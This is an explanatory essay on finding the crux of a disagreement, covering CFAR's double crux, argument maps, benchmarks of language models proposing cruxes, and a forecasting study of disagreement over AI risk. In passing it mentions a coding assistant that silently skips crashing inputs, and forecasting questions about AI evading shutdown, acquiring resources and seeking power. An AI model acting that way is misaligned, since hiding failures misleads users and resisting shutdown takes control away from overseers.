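# Can Language Models Reliably Find the Crux of a Disagreement?

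## What a crux is

A crux is a premise that a person's conclusion depends on. If they changed their mind about the premise, they would also change their conclusion, or at least revise it substantially. The term is used mostly when discussing disagreements. Two people who disagree about a policy or a diagnosis usually disagree about many smaller things too, but most of those could be settled either way without changing either person's conclusion. This use of the term spread from workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for reasoning and disagreeing productively.

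Researchers who study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have since taken up the idea of a crux. They hope a model could read a long quarrel, or a long stretch of its own reasoning, and pick out the few questions worth a person's time. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that silently skips every input that crashes its program. Whether those inputs matter is a crux of the decision to accept the assistant's work, and the person deciding may never learn that the question came up.

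Suppose Marsh and Doyle sit on the council of a town that may close its main shopping street to cars. Marsh thinks shop revenue will be intact a year after the closure, and Doyle thinks it will have fallen. They spend most of a meeting on delivery hours, discussing whether vans could unload before ten, who would enforce that, and what the butcher would do. How customers reach the street comes up only once, in passing. Marsh assumes most come on foot or by bus, while Doyle assumes most drive.

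Each councillor's conclusion is the claim they argue for, either that revenue will hold or that it will fall. A premise is a statement that someone offers, or silently assumes, in support of a conclusion. One of Doyle's premises is "Shops will run short of stock if vans can't unload at midday." Doyle's argument also needs the premise that drivers who lose their parking will shop elsewhere. This premise is implicit because Doyle never states it.

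Suppose somebody spends two weeks counting how customers travel to the street. If most drive, Marsh will give up the forecast, and if most walk, Doyle will. How customers travel is therefore a crux for both, and because they disagree about it, it is a double crux. Delivery hours are not a crux, because Doyle would still expect customers to stop coming even if the council found an unloading scheme that pleased everyone.

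### The strict definition and the graded one

CFAR defines a double crux in terms of two statements. A is the statement in dispute, such as "middle-school pupils should wear uniforms", and B is another statement, such as "uniforms soften class distinctions". B is a double crux if the two people also disagree about B, the one who believes A would stop believing it on learning that B is false, and the one who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. Once they find such a B, they agree on what the answer depends on, which CFAR counts as progress even before anyone has checked whether B is true.

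One of the two conditions about changing one's mind can hold without the other. Doyle might think that a year of roadworks will drive off the pedestrians too. How customers travel would then be a crux only for Marsh, and a count that supported Marsh would not change Doyle's mind.

A strict crux need not be unique either, because beliefs rest on other beliefs. Marsh's view of how customers travel may itself hang on an old bus survey, and then the survey's accuracy is a crux as well. An exercise sheet from 2019, the Harvard Emerging Tech Policy Network's *Problem area prioritization exercise* (2019), picks out one link of such a chain: the nearest deeper belief that would resolve the disagreement if it were different. CFAR's advice is to keep digging past that point until the pair reach something they can look up or test. (The conversation technique built on this, which also goes by the name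 of double crux, has its own rules and its own problems.)

But people seldom hold beliefs as all or nothing. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts it as a disagreement when one person thinks a statement is 60% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely, and requires only that B could change someone's mind about A. This leads to a graded definition, in which B is a crux for A to the extent that learning whether B is true would change a person's probability for A. That extent depends on how far P(A | B), the probability the person would give A if B were true, is from P(A | not B). If the two are equal, B is irrelevant to that person's belief about A. If they are far apart and on opposite sides of one half, B is also a crux in the strict sense.

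The Forecasting Research Institute used a graded definition of a crux when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most "in expectation". This means weighting each possible change in belief by its probability, so a question with one dramatic but nearly impossible answer may rank below a less dramatic question whose answers are about equally likely. Under a graded definition, almost any relevant fact is a crux to some degree, so anyone looking for cruxes has to rank the candidates and decide where to stop.

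### What people mistake for a crux

The point that takes up the most time in a disagreement is often not the crux. CFAR describes fidgeting while someone spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed your mind. The Forecasting Research Institute saw something similar on a larger scale. Commonly discussed topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, did not look like strong cruxes for its participants.

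A strong argument isn't necessarily a crux either. Doyle may be able to show beyond doubt that midday unloading is impossible, and Marsh can accept this without revising the revenue forecast. Whether a premise is a crux depends on what else would have to be given up if it were false, not on how well the evidence supports it. An essential premise that both sides hold, such as Marsh and Doyle's shared assumption that shops need customers, also isn't a double crux.

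The reasons people give may not include the crux. The EA Forum, a discussion site, has an entry on cruxes that pairs the idea with that of a "true rejection", the reason someone really rejects a view. Critics often raise a different objection, and would still reject the view if that objection were completely answered. Sabien points out that a person who wants to win has a motive to hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste effort on the other ten. Other people don't know their own crux. They may see their stated reason refuted, notice that their view hasn't changed, and only then discover that they had another reason. People also leave some reasons unsaid. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed 1,943 conclusions from podcast interviews about AI and found that 76% of them relied on at least one implicit premise.

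In a group of more than two people, the claim that divides them most evenly may well be a crux, but it doesn't have to be, because a crux depends on how one person's opinions affect each other, not on how opinions are spread across the group. The prototype in *Finding cruxes in T3C* looks for claims that divide a group. It was built for Talk to the City, a tool that summarises public comments. For each subtopic, it prompts a language model for a "crux claim" that best splits the speakers into those who would agree and those who would disagree. Forty residents could split twenty against twenty on whether the council consulted them early enough, even if nobody's forecast of shop revenue depended on the answer.

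### When there is no single crux

Some conclusions have several supports, each sufficient on its own, so no single support is a crux. A reader commenting on *Death by a Single Cut*, an online essay about the structure of beliefs, gives an example. Albert tells you that he has converted to Christianity, and Beth tells you that he told her so. If you found out that you had only dreamed your conversation with Albert, you would be a little less sure, but Beth's word would still make the conversion likely.

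Argument theorists call the two arrangements convergent and linked. In a convergent argument, each of two premises supports the claim by itself; in a linked argument, neither does so without the other (Stab and Gurevych, *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, 2016). If a person's only argument is linked, each of its premises is a crux, but in a convergent argument perhaps neither is. For example, if Marsh also believes that a new tram stop will bring in enough shoppers to replace the drivers, the fortnight of counting may not change Marsh's view.

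There are cases in between. CFAR mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Someone who holds all eight can lose any three and keep the conclusion, so no single one is a crux. But if they held only five, losing any one would undo the conclusion, so each would be a crux. Two people could therefore have the same standards and the same conclusion, and differ only in how many of the eight they hold.

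Many small differences can also add up to a large one. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. By their own forecasts, learning the answer to one of the best questions they had found would close about 5% of that gap. The two groups also favoured fairly different questions. The concerned group's top cruxes tended to be about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

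The institute suggests that this may be normal, because if a single question could be expected to shrink a large disagreement, the parties would already disagree less. That argument holds when both sides give the same odds on the answer, but not in general. With the same odds, each person's current belief is an average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible answer, and both use the same weights, so on average the gap stays as wide as before. A question can close a gap when the two sides expect opposite answers, as the question of how customers travel can for Marsh and Doyle. The institute's participants didn't find a powerful question of this kind that would resolve by 2030.

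Other disputes arise because the parties use a word differently. By "shop revenue", Marsh may mean the takings of the whole street, including new cafés, while Doyle means the takings of the shops that are there now. They could agree on every figure in next year's accounts and still contradict each other. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a dispute as verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language used to describe them. Looking for a factual crux in such a dispute is pointless, but clarifying the word may end it. Words for probability are especially easy to misunderstand. Sabien retells the story of CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

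The parties may also want different things. Suppose the councillors come to agree that revenue will dip slightly. Marsh still votes for the closure because he thinks quiet and clean air are worth it, and Doyle votes against it because the dip will put the butcher out of business. A value can count as a crux under both the Harvard exercise sheet and the strict definition, but here there is no factual question whose answer would settle the vote. Real disputes often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. When Koçak and colleagues compared what Sam Altman and Ray Dalio had each said about AI and jobs, they traced the disagreement to two premises about cause and effect and two about what is desirable. *TruthSplit* (2026), which describes a system for comparing perspectives on an argument, has separate categories for clashes of values, differences of definition, gaps between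 assumptions, and cases where people share values but rank them differently. A crux-finder needs a category for disagreements about values, because otherwise it will supply a factual crux even for disputes that have none.

### Three things that studies measure

Studies of crux-finding by language models don't all look for the same object.

Koçak and colleagues stay closest to Marsh and Doyle. They use several language models to extract each speaker's premises and look for pairs that conflict. A conflict that doesn't depend on any other is a root divergence, and one that would disappear along with its root is derivative. If the councillors also clashed over whether the car park will lose money, that conflict would probably be derivative of the one about how customers travel. The method works on what people said, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge may differ from the private reasoning behind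 an opinion. A root divergence is therefore a candidate crux, since nobody has asked the speaker whether giving up the premise would change the conclusion.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a question about a coming event whose outcome should shift belief about a bigger question. Asked whether the United States will have a recession within two years, a model might propose the question of whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract in the next six months. The score depends on how far the price in a prediction market, where people bet on the bigger question, moves around the time the smaller one resolves. It therefore reflects the beliefs of bettors rather than the disputants, who need not have mentioned data centres at all. In the shopping street dispute, whether a shoe shop gives notice on its lease might be an excellent crux of this sort even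 if neither councillor's argument involves it.

Reber and colleagues study a model's disagreements with itself. They have a model forecast the same event many times and define a crux as a sub-question on which these runs (complete answers, each with its own reasoning) disagree, and where a different answer may have changed the conclusion. This can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning of the word. In their example, a model forecasts whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. If every run holds the same belief about the airline's cash, then cash is not a crux, even if every forecast depends heavily on it. A person checking the forecast might want to examine that belief first. Conversely, a sub-question can count as a crux even when the runs that disagree on it reach the same conclusion. In a basketball forecast, one run may pick a team because it rarely loses the ball, while another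 thinks the team is careless with the ball but picks it anyway because it rebounds well. Reber and colleagues weight every crux equally in their scores, so they can't tell which ones would have changed the forecast.

The three tasks require different skills. One requires careful reading, another requires predicting what will happen and when the market will react, and the last requires knowing where one's own reasoning is shaky. So a good score on any one of them is weak evidence about the others.

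### What "reliably" requires

A reliable crux-finder has to name the real cruxes and leave out the false ones, and doing either alone is easy. A model that lists forty questions about the shopping street will almost certainly include how customers travel, but the councillors will have to sift through thirty-nine others. Reber and colleagues therefore use two separate scores. Coverage is the share of the reference cruxes that a method's list includes, and the other score is the share of the method's list that matches anything in the reference.

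The answer should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. It shouldn't matter whether Marsh or Doyle spoke first, or whether the word in the minutes is "customers" or "shoppers". Order can also affect how cruxes are scored. Reber and colleagues use a small model to score whether two cruxes match, and they average its scores for both orders because the score can change when the order is reversed.

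Some small changes of wording do change the question. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, Dai and colleagues had models propose cruxes for whether any of the jewels would come back by the end of the year. One was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The two scored 0.924 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The market moved on the arrests, and the charges four days later added little information, so the first question scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002. (A bit is the uncertainty that the result of a fair coin toss removes.) A test of stability has to use true paraphrases, so this pair would be unsuitable.

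Finally, a score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models that Dai and colleagues tested, averaged 0.016 bits per crux. Picking a moment at random, with no crux at all, averages 0.007, and only three of the eight models beat that by a statistically significant margin. In Reber and colleagues' basketball forecasts, the cruxes that a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted shared 13.4% of their groupings with the cruxes its runs actually split on, compared with 39.2% when the labels on the two lists are shuffled at random. For council meetings, a fair baseline might be to name the topic that took up the most minutes, which for Marsh and Doyle would be delivery hours.

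## How two people look for their own crux

The most direct way to find a crux is to ask the people who disagree. In an ordinary argument, each person guesses at how the other's beliefs fit together and attacks whatever looks important, although each knows their own beliefs far better. In the conversation technique called double crux, both people instead search their own beliefs and say candidly what they find. In 2016, CFAR published a "folk recipe" for the technique, because its staff were still experimenting with it.

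### The procedure

The pair need to start with a real disagreement. One group that met to practise chose organ donation after death, but found that they all approved of it and couldn't think of a reason to oppose it.

Marsh and Doyle don't have this trouble. They start from the claim that the closure will hurt the shops, which is too vague to test. CFAR tells people to define their terms and find a specific case. For example, it is easier to discuss whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday than whether he should be more sociable. The councillors agree to compare the combined takings of the shops now on the street in the twelfth month after the closure with their takings in the same month before it. Marsh expects takings to fall by 5% at most, and Doyle expects a larger fall. If Marsh had been counting new cafés all along, the dispute might have ended here,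 and CFAR would call that a success.

Next, each writes a list of cruxes alone, so that neither anchors on the other's ideas. Marsh writes that most customers come on foot or by bus, and that people stay longer on a street without traffic. Doyle writes that most customers drive, that drivers who can't park will shop elsewhere, and that shops will run short of stock if vans can't unload at midday. Then they question each other. Marsh asks whether Doyle would expect takings to hold up if the council solved the unloading problem. Doyle says no and crosses unloading off the list. Marsh crosses off the point about people staying longer, because he would expect steady takings even if they didn't. Both lists still include how customers travel.

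Before they count anyone, they check that the answer would change their minds. CFAR calls this step "resonating". Each person imagines getting one answer and then the other, and watches for any reluctance to draw the conclusion. Suppose Doyle imagines a count in which 70% of customers walk, and still expects takings to fall. He explains that a customer on foot buys two chops, while one with a car buys half a lamb. So the crux is the share of takings that comes from drivers. Marsh does the same check on this new crux and agrees that if drivers do most of the spending, his forecast is wrong.

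Finally, they repeat the process one level down. Marsh's view of who spends the money comes from an old bus survey, and Doyle's comes from the butcher. Neither would trust either source over a two-week survey at the till of how customers travelled and what they spent. They still disagree about next year's takings, but they agree on what to check.

This exchange goes smoothly because both councillors are cooperating. CFAR assumes that each person accepts they may be wrong, believes the other is sincere, wants to know the answer and thinks there is one. CFAR also describes a weaker version for when only one person knows the technique. In that case, proposing to discuss "the underlying reasons for our beliefs" can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. CFAR advises going first by saying what would change your own mind and asking what the other person sees that you don't. Sabien adds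 that the technique may be the wrong tool when time is short, the issue is minor or the relationship is strained.

### Finding one's own cruxes

Doyle dismissed the unloading problem after a moment's thought. Many people find this step much harder, and CFAR admitted that its teaching was weakest here, where it saw "some form of magic in the search for cruxes". Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor, later developed a preparatory class called Finding Cruxes.

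Most of the advice is about getting past the first reasons that come to mind. Someone who can't say why they favour school uniforms can describe the better school they imagine and look for what makes it better. They can also make a bold claim and listen for their own doubts. "Uniforms would halve bullying" may sound wrong to them as soon as they say it, while a weaker claim about more open kinds of bullying may still sound right.

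Other clues come up in conversation. One instructor, who had spent a year developing the technique, watches for surprise. In a real argument about open borders, one person was surprised to learn that the other expected almost no extra immigration to the United States if the borders opened. That was their double crux, and they settled it with published statistics and a rough estimate. Another clue is an argument that should change someone's mind but doesn't. For example, someone who doesn't care about cutting carbon emissions may agree with everything you say about the damage from warming, but think things are already so bad that only deliberately engineering the climate will help.

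Sometimes there is no crux to find yet. If a friend asked whether to quit their job and sell balloons on the streets of Guatemala, you would probably say no, but you might have no better reason than that it seems odd. The friend would have to explain that they hate the job and love Guatemala before you had any beliefs specific enough to contain a crux. Anyone who wrote out your cruxes before that conversation would have had to invent most of them.

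People may also list the reasons they can defend instead of the ones that persuade them. Someone might argue for school uniforms by citing effects on bullying, when they are really persuaded by a feeling that they would have been happier at school in a uniform. They leave that out because it seems like a weak argument. Resonating is supposed to catch this, but it relies on the same introspection that produced the list, and people are often wrong about their own reasons.

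The technique can also keep people examining their own beliefs when they should be looking up facts. A reader of Sabien's chapter describes a discussion much like people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. The participants searched their existing beliefs for something testable when they could have opened a textbook.

### How often two people share a crux

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that the cruxes that the technique is meant to find rarely exist. On most difficult topics, a thoughtful person's confidence rests on many considerations of moderate weight, so losing any one of them changes little. Lewis doubts that God exists, but would remain fairly sceptical even if the argument from the existence of evil failed. A believer who came to accept that argument might likewise have other grounds for belief. Shared cruxes should be rarer still.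 If two people each had a crux on one topic in five, independently, both would have one on only one topic in twenty-five, and those cruxes might differ.

A question may be a crux for only one of the two people. Lewis has a bet with a fellow researcher, Carl Shulman, about the quality of one institute's research. Losing would change Lewis's view substantially, but Shulman might lose and still think well of the institute.

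Lewis recommends doing what good philosophers do. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view. The two then rank these by how much their confidence would shift if they changed their mind about each one, and by how open they are to changing it. They discuss the most promising one first and move on when the next looks more useful. The considerations don't have to be shared or decisive on their own. Philosophers following this approach will even pass over a true double crux. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by moral rules, may know that their whole dispute about euthanasia comes from that difference. They discuss something else because neither is likely to abandon their ethical theory in one conversation.

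The instructor who looks for surprise agreed that pairs often find no double crux, and that a crux for one person is still very useful. But the instructor argued that someone with many reasons for a belief can still have a single crux, because the reasons may all depend on one assumption. You might believe that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and your general trust in science. If you learned that you were standing on the Moon, those reasons would all become irrelevant without being refuted. On this view, the two people in many stubborn disputes accept each other's evidence but disagree about whether it applies.

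Another teacher suggested that people commonly hold a belief almost entirely for one reason and add other justifications later. This teacher also said the technique would be highly valuable if pairs could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements, but hardly worth pursuing if they could find them in only 10 to 25%.

Neither side has published a count. Both may be right, because they draw on different kinds of dispute. CFAR staff give examples such as two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party, or a company's founders deciding whether to put most of their effort into the product. These people want much the same thing and have a decision to make. Lewis's examples include the existence of God and the top rate of tax. A test of crux-finding, by people or models, could therefore get very different results depending on which kind of dispute it used.

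### Whether the technique works

Sabien wrote in CFAR's handbook that double crux had "yet to receive formal study". The closest thing to a trial that its teachers have described is an informal comparison at one workshop, for which they gave no scores. Half the participants learned double crux in the usual way, while the other half discussed how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double-crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But the other group hadn't been told to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and that instruction alone might explain the difference.

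The rest of the evidence is testimony, including CFAR's reports of several hundred successes. Critics answer that people who choose to attend a workshop, sometimes paying thousands of dollars, and enjoy the company there would probably praise the technique whether or not it worked. Lewis suspects that the benefit comes from the humility and good faith that double crux requires, and that people who have those would do just as well without it. The workshop comparison is weak evidence against this, since both groups had lessons in how to disagree well.

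In an adversarial collaboration, which is like a more formal double crux, scientists with competing theories design a study together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and they agree in advance on which results should change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scientists who had taken part whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these scientists had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did. One objected to the question because they considered scientists' prior beliefs irrelevant to science.

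### Eight weeks on the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk was an adversarial collaboration of this kind. It followed a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI.

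So the institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that it recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year.

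The sceptics read background material arguing for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

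Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They considered four questions more carefully, for an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it were. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how likely each person would consider a catastrophe if the answer were no.

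By the end, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

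Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups stayed about 20 percentage points apart. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The sceptics could explain why making AI systems safe might be a hard technical problem, and why competition might make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists themselves rather than asking participants whether they felt understood, and a few participants complained of being misread.

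### The questions they found

The median forecasts for five of the questions show how differently the two groups responded to the same possible news. "Risk" here means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
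| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
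| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row needn't fit together as one person's beliefs would.

For both groups, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group cared most about alignment researchers, and the sceptics about superforecasters. The study's researchers think the most likely explanation is that a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new evidence. Apart from this shared interest, the two groups' top five questions didn't overlap. The sceptics' questions included lethal technologies and whether an AI would be caught interfering in an election, while the concerned group's included alignment and war.

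A question that matters a great deal to one side can widen the gap between the two sides' forecasts. Both groups thought it unlikely that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they don't, the median concerned participant's forecast rises to 32%, while the sceptics' doesn't change. This question would widen the gap more than any other in expectation.

The best shared crux was the question about dangerous abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, or a similar group would test for these. The researchers illustrate the calculation with the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant, Yael. Blake puts the risk at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so the gap grows to about 30 points.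 If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4%, Blake's hardly changes, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Blake sees a 15% chance that evaluators will find the abilities and Yael a 31.5% chance, which the researchers combine into about 22%.

On that basis they expect the gap to narrow from 22.7 points to 21.48. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the published figure seems to come from reducing the original gap by 5.35%, a percentage they calculated on a logarithmic scale. Either way, the gap narrows by about one point. Nearly all of that change comes from Yael growing less worried if nothing alarming turns up. It also depends on giving Blake's odds some weight, because by Yael's own odds the possible rise and fall cancel out and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points.

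The sceptics' low forecasts limited how much they could expect any question to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, because their average future forecast would then exceed 0.1%. A question on an important topic can also fail because of its wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, whatever their goals. Yet when the staff asked whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this, the answer made no difference to the median person in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations wouldn't be hard to produce, and another said everything depended on who was judging.

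### Where the disagreement was

The participants did learn something about why they disagreed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI able to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields would exist by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

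Defining the bad outcome as extinction can't explain most of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned participants and its sceptics. One reader of the institute's summary objected to its focus on extinction, which they thought perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. But when asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant still gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

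Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about AI from podcast interviews and reached a similar conclusion. In both studies, people differed in their forecasts, their models of cause and effect, and their ideas of intelligence and control more than in their moral views. So the collaboration could describe the disagreement without finding a question that would soon settle it.

A model that reads a transcript of such a dispute has less information than the participants, who could question each other for weeks. If it reports that no single question due by 2030 would close most of the gap, it may well be right, but a test that always expects a crux would mark it wrong. One study of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed so strongly, can't show how common such disputes are. The researchers also looked at one question at a time, so several answers together might have moved people further, and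 nearly all their questions had to resolve within seven years. A model should still find a crux when there is one, such as how customers reach the shopping street. A fair test would include disputes with and without a single crux and give credit for telling them apart.

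## Drawing each side's argument as a map

Marsh and Doyle found their crux by questioning each other. Someone who has only the minutes of their meeting can't question them, but can draw an argument map, a diagram showing which statements support or attack which others. The logician Richard Whately drew arguments as trees in an 1826 textbook, and the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore charted court evidence in a similar way in the early twentieth century. Few people copied them, possibly because large maps took so much writing and rewriting. Software has since made revision easy, and teachers now use maps to teach reasoning.

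### How to draw one

In an argument map, the conclusion goes at the top and the reasons go underneath, split into single statements so that a reader can accept one and reject another. "Most of the money comes from drivers, who'll go elsewhere if they can't park" has to become two statements, because Marsh disputes only the first half.

Next, the mapper works out which premises depend on each other. Doyle's two premises about drivers are linked, because the shops would lose few sales from drivers who spend very little or who would park round the corner and come anyway. The unloading problem is an independent reason, since empty shelves would reduce sales even if nobody came by car. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) taught students to group linked premises under one bracket labelled "because" and to give each independent reason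 a separate bracket. Objections go under a bracket labelled "however", and a dashed border marks an implicit premise.

An objection can attack a premise or the step from the premise to the conclusion. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. "The lawn isn't wet" attacks the premise, while "The sprinkler ran overnight" accepts the premise but attacks the step from it to the conclusion, which argument theorists call an undercut.

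The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of that step in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, explain his scheme with a city debating protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should add them, and the data, or grounds, are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. The warrant is the rule that makes the data relevant, in this case that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. People often leave it unsaid. Backing, such as road-safety research, supports the warrant rather than the claim. A rebuttal names a case where the claim may fail, such as a street where losing a traffic lane would delay ambulances. In Doyle's argument, the drivers' spending is the data and "drivers who can't park will shop elsewhere" is the warrant.

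Here is a map of the dispute, with Doyle's conclusion at the top and Marsh's reasons as objections:

- The shops' takings will fall by more than 5%. (Doyle accepts this, Marsh rejects it.)
  - Because:
    - 1\. Drivers bring in a large share of the takings. (Doyle accepts, Marsh rejects.)
      - However: 2. The old bus survey was right that few customers drive. (Doyle rejects, Marsh accepts.)
    - 3\. Drivers who can't park will shop elsewhere. (Both accept.)
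    - However, against the step from 1 and 3 to the conclusion: 4. A new tram stop will bring in enough shoppers to replace the drivers. (Doyle rejects, Marsh accepts.)
  - Because:
    - 5\. Vans won't be able to unload at midday. (Both accept.)
    - 6\. Shops that can't restock at midday will lose sales. (Both accept.)

Writing out the premises can show that one is stronger than the argument needs. Doyle had been saying that drivers do most of the spending, but a smaller share would be enough. If drivers account for a third of takings and all of them leave, takings fall by a third.

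### Reading candidate cruxes off the map

The candidates for the crux are the premises that one councillor accepts and the other rejects: the drivers' share, the bus survey and the tram stop. This excludes the statements about vans. For each candidate, the mapper then supposes that a councillor has changed his mind about it and checks whether his conclusion still follows.

Suppose no tram stop is planned. If Marsh accepted that drivers bring in a large share of the takings, he would have no objection left on the map and would have to accept Doyle's conclusion, so the drivers' share passes the check as a candidate crux for him. With the tram stop back on the map, neither point is a crux, because he can give up either his point about drivers or the tram stop and still keep his forecast.

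GroundWork, the software that Vink and colleagues built, lets a user run this check on a collection of documents. The user sets a piece of evidence aside, and a language model then judges whether the claim still has support. In one of their worked scenarios, an analyst compares the claim that the United States can close its shortfall in rare-earth magnets within five years with the claim that it can't. Most of the evidence, such as the country's reliance on China, describes a problem that both claims assume. The claims differ on whether new processing plants and magnet factories can grow fast enough.

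### Whether mapping helps people

Cullen and colleagues taught argument mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton, in a twelve-week seminar that ran seven times between 2013 and 2017. The students mapped excerpts from philosophy papers in small groups, drew more maps for homework and got written feedback every week. Before and after the seminar, they took a logical-reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On average, they got 2.6 more questions right the second time, while 56 students who hadn't taken the seminar got about 0.5 more. The seminar group's extra improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay also scored 15 seminar essays 0.87 standard deviations above 44 essays from a lecture course.

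The university's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, so the researchers compared the seminar students mainly with students who had wanted a place and not got one. The seminar group started with somewhat lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this cuts the seminar group's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. A bigger problem is that the seminar students practised analysing arguments for at least ten hours a week, with three instructors in class. No comparison group did the same work without maps, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from drawing maps.

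A smaller trial, reported in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, comes closer to that comparison. For eight weeks, 81 psychology students were in a mapping group, a group that learned to write hierarchical outlines, or a control group. At the end, the mapping group did better than the controls on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group did better than the controls on analysis and inductive reasoning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from setting an argument out in order, with or without a map.

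Van Gelder (2006), a developer of one mapping method, objects in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* that outside trials usually leave out the intensive practice and then find smaller gains. The objection is fair, but it also suggests that much of the gain comes from the practice rather than the mapping.

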